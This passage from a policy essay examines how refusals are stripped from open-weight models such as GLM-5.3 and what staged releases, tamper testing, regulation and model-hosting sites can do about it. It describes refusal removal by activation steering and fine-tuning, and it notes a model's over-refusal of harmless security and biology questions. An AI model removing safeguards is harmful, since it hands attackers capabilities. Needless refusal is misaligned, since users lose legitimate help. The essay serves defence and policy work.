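Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, argues that fears of open weights owe at least as much to competition as to safety hazards. American companies that sell closed models stand to lose customers to free Chinese ones, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say that China's embrace of open weights is closing the capability gap between the two countries. Suspicion about motives is a reason to prefer results from testers with less at stake, but not to disbelieve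 the measurements. AISI, which belongs to neither country's government and sells nothing, also found that the gap was narrow and that refusals barely mattered.

Hacking is a further complication because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 can also help people secure their systems. Over-refusal is a problem too, and Wright notes that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 turned down harmless questions about security and biology. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removal "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. That is a fair description of what happens to the model, but whether it is reassuring depends on how good the answers are and who is asking. Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

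### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a model in stages, first to a small group, then as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. It can reverse every stage except the last.

What a developer learns from a trial before releasing the weights depends on what it lets users do. If they can only write prompts, the trial reveals little about how the model behaves when someone alters it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer might offer fine-tuning during the trial without restricting the data, to see realistic misuse while it can still respond. This is risky, and a clever attacker would wait for the weights. But careless or merely curious users won't wait, and the developer can learn a great deal from them.

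They also discuss ways to let people run a model without handing over all of it. In a *split deployment*, the user's computer runs some of the layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The user could still steer activations in their own layers but not in the developer's, and couldn't use the model if the developer stopped running its layers. The two computers have to exchange data for every token, which makes the model slower, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Nobody yet knows how much it would cost to reconstruct them for a large model.

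Other options are further from practical use. *Hardware locking* ties a model to particular secure chips, which most users don't have. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer run an encrypted model without decrypting it, but current systems work only for models with tens of millions of weights. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest of the seven models that Mishra and colleagues steered, is several times too big.

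Z.ai's two-week delay was a small staged release. The delay was evidently too short, or the safeguards too weak, to make much difference to anyone who wanted to remove the model's refusals. A delay of that length might be more useful for warning software companies and giving them time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find.

Özcan and colleagues propose making the final stage conditional. Under their tiered approach, a developer opens a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and more dangerous models stay at a more restricted tier. The weak point is enforcement because, as they note, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

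### Testing the altered model first

If the release decision depends on what the model can do without its refusals, someone has to measure that before release, but few developers appear to do so. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models, and gpt-oss is the only such model they know was tested with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Most of their examples are from 2025, so practice may have improved since, but they also say that no standard procedure exists.

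*Guardrails Under Test* calls for developers to test how well a model resists abliteration before releasing it openly. The result would be useful, but this is the less important of two possible tests. Passing it shows that the attacks the testers tried didn't work, and several defences that withstood one attack have failed against another. A rule that rewarded developers for passing would also encourage them to train against whichever attack the test used. Casper and colleagues similarly worry that developers could satisfy weak evaluations with superficial safeguards.

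The more useful requirement is to remove the refusals first and then measure what the model can do. To pass, a developer has to show that the altered model, with web access and tools, gives an attacker little that they couldn't already get. Hiding the refusal direction wouldn't be a way to pass. The main drawback is cost, since a university group or small company can't spend what OpenAI did on testing gpt-oss. Scaling the test to the model's ability would help, since a model with a billion weights doesn't need the same scrutiny as GLM-5.3.

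Governments already do some of the testing, but they do it late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. By then a refusal-free version had been on sale for over two weeks. Such reports can still warn defenders, but they can't inform a release decision that the developer has already made.

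### What the rules require

No US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework under which the biggest developers would voluntarily submit new models for a government safety check before release. Wright reports that the details of the check aren't public and that all open-source models are exempt. At a White House summit on 29 September, company leaders signed an agreement to police themselves, which the president reportedly described as "morally binding".

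The exemption seems backwards on safety grounds, because a check before release matters most when the release can't be undone. A better argument for it is that it protects small developers and researchers. But the framework is for the biggest companies, so it could cover their open models without affecting anyone else's.

The EU's AI Act covers both open and closed general-purpose models. Özcan and colleagues describe the Code of Practice that accompanied it in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Code advises developers of both kinds of model to adopt technical safety measures before release. For open models, which are hard to monitor once released, it emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks. This emphasis is right as long as the safeguards include more than training the model to refuse.

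China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services also applied to both open and closed models when Özcan and colleagues reviewed them in July 2025. The measures dealt mainly with controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. A model could presumably meet many of these requirements through how it answers prompts, but altering its activations undoes that behaviour.

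Rules for developers also don't cover much of what happened with GLM-5.3. A Chinese lab built the model, and an American startup removed its refusals and sold access to the modified version. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Wright, was alarmed that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". *Guardrails Under Test* proposes obligations for inference providers, the companies that run models for paying customers. These companies are much easier to regulate than people with private copies because they have addresses and payment records, and they can put a filter in front of a model whose refusals have been removed.

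Websites that distribute models are a harder case. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and in early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other refusal-free versions stayed up, and the company didn't tell Stokel-Walker why. The policy depends on what a model is designed for, so an uploader can satisfy it by changing the name. A rule based on what the model can do would be harder to evade, but the site would have to test thousands of models.

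A site that hosts models could start by identifying which ones are altered copies of others. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights alone, as well as watermarks that a developer can build into the weights. This might work for suppressed refusals in particular, because the edit stayed almost intact under later training in the fine-tuning study. The site could compare an unlabelled upload with the original model and check for that edit. Removing the altered copies wouldn't delete those people had already downloaded, but it would make altered models harder to find for anyone not searching hard.
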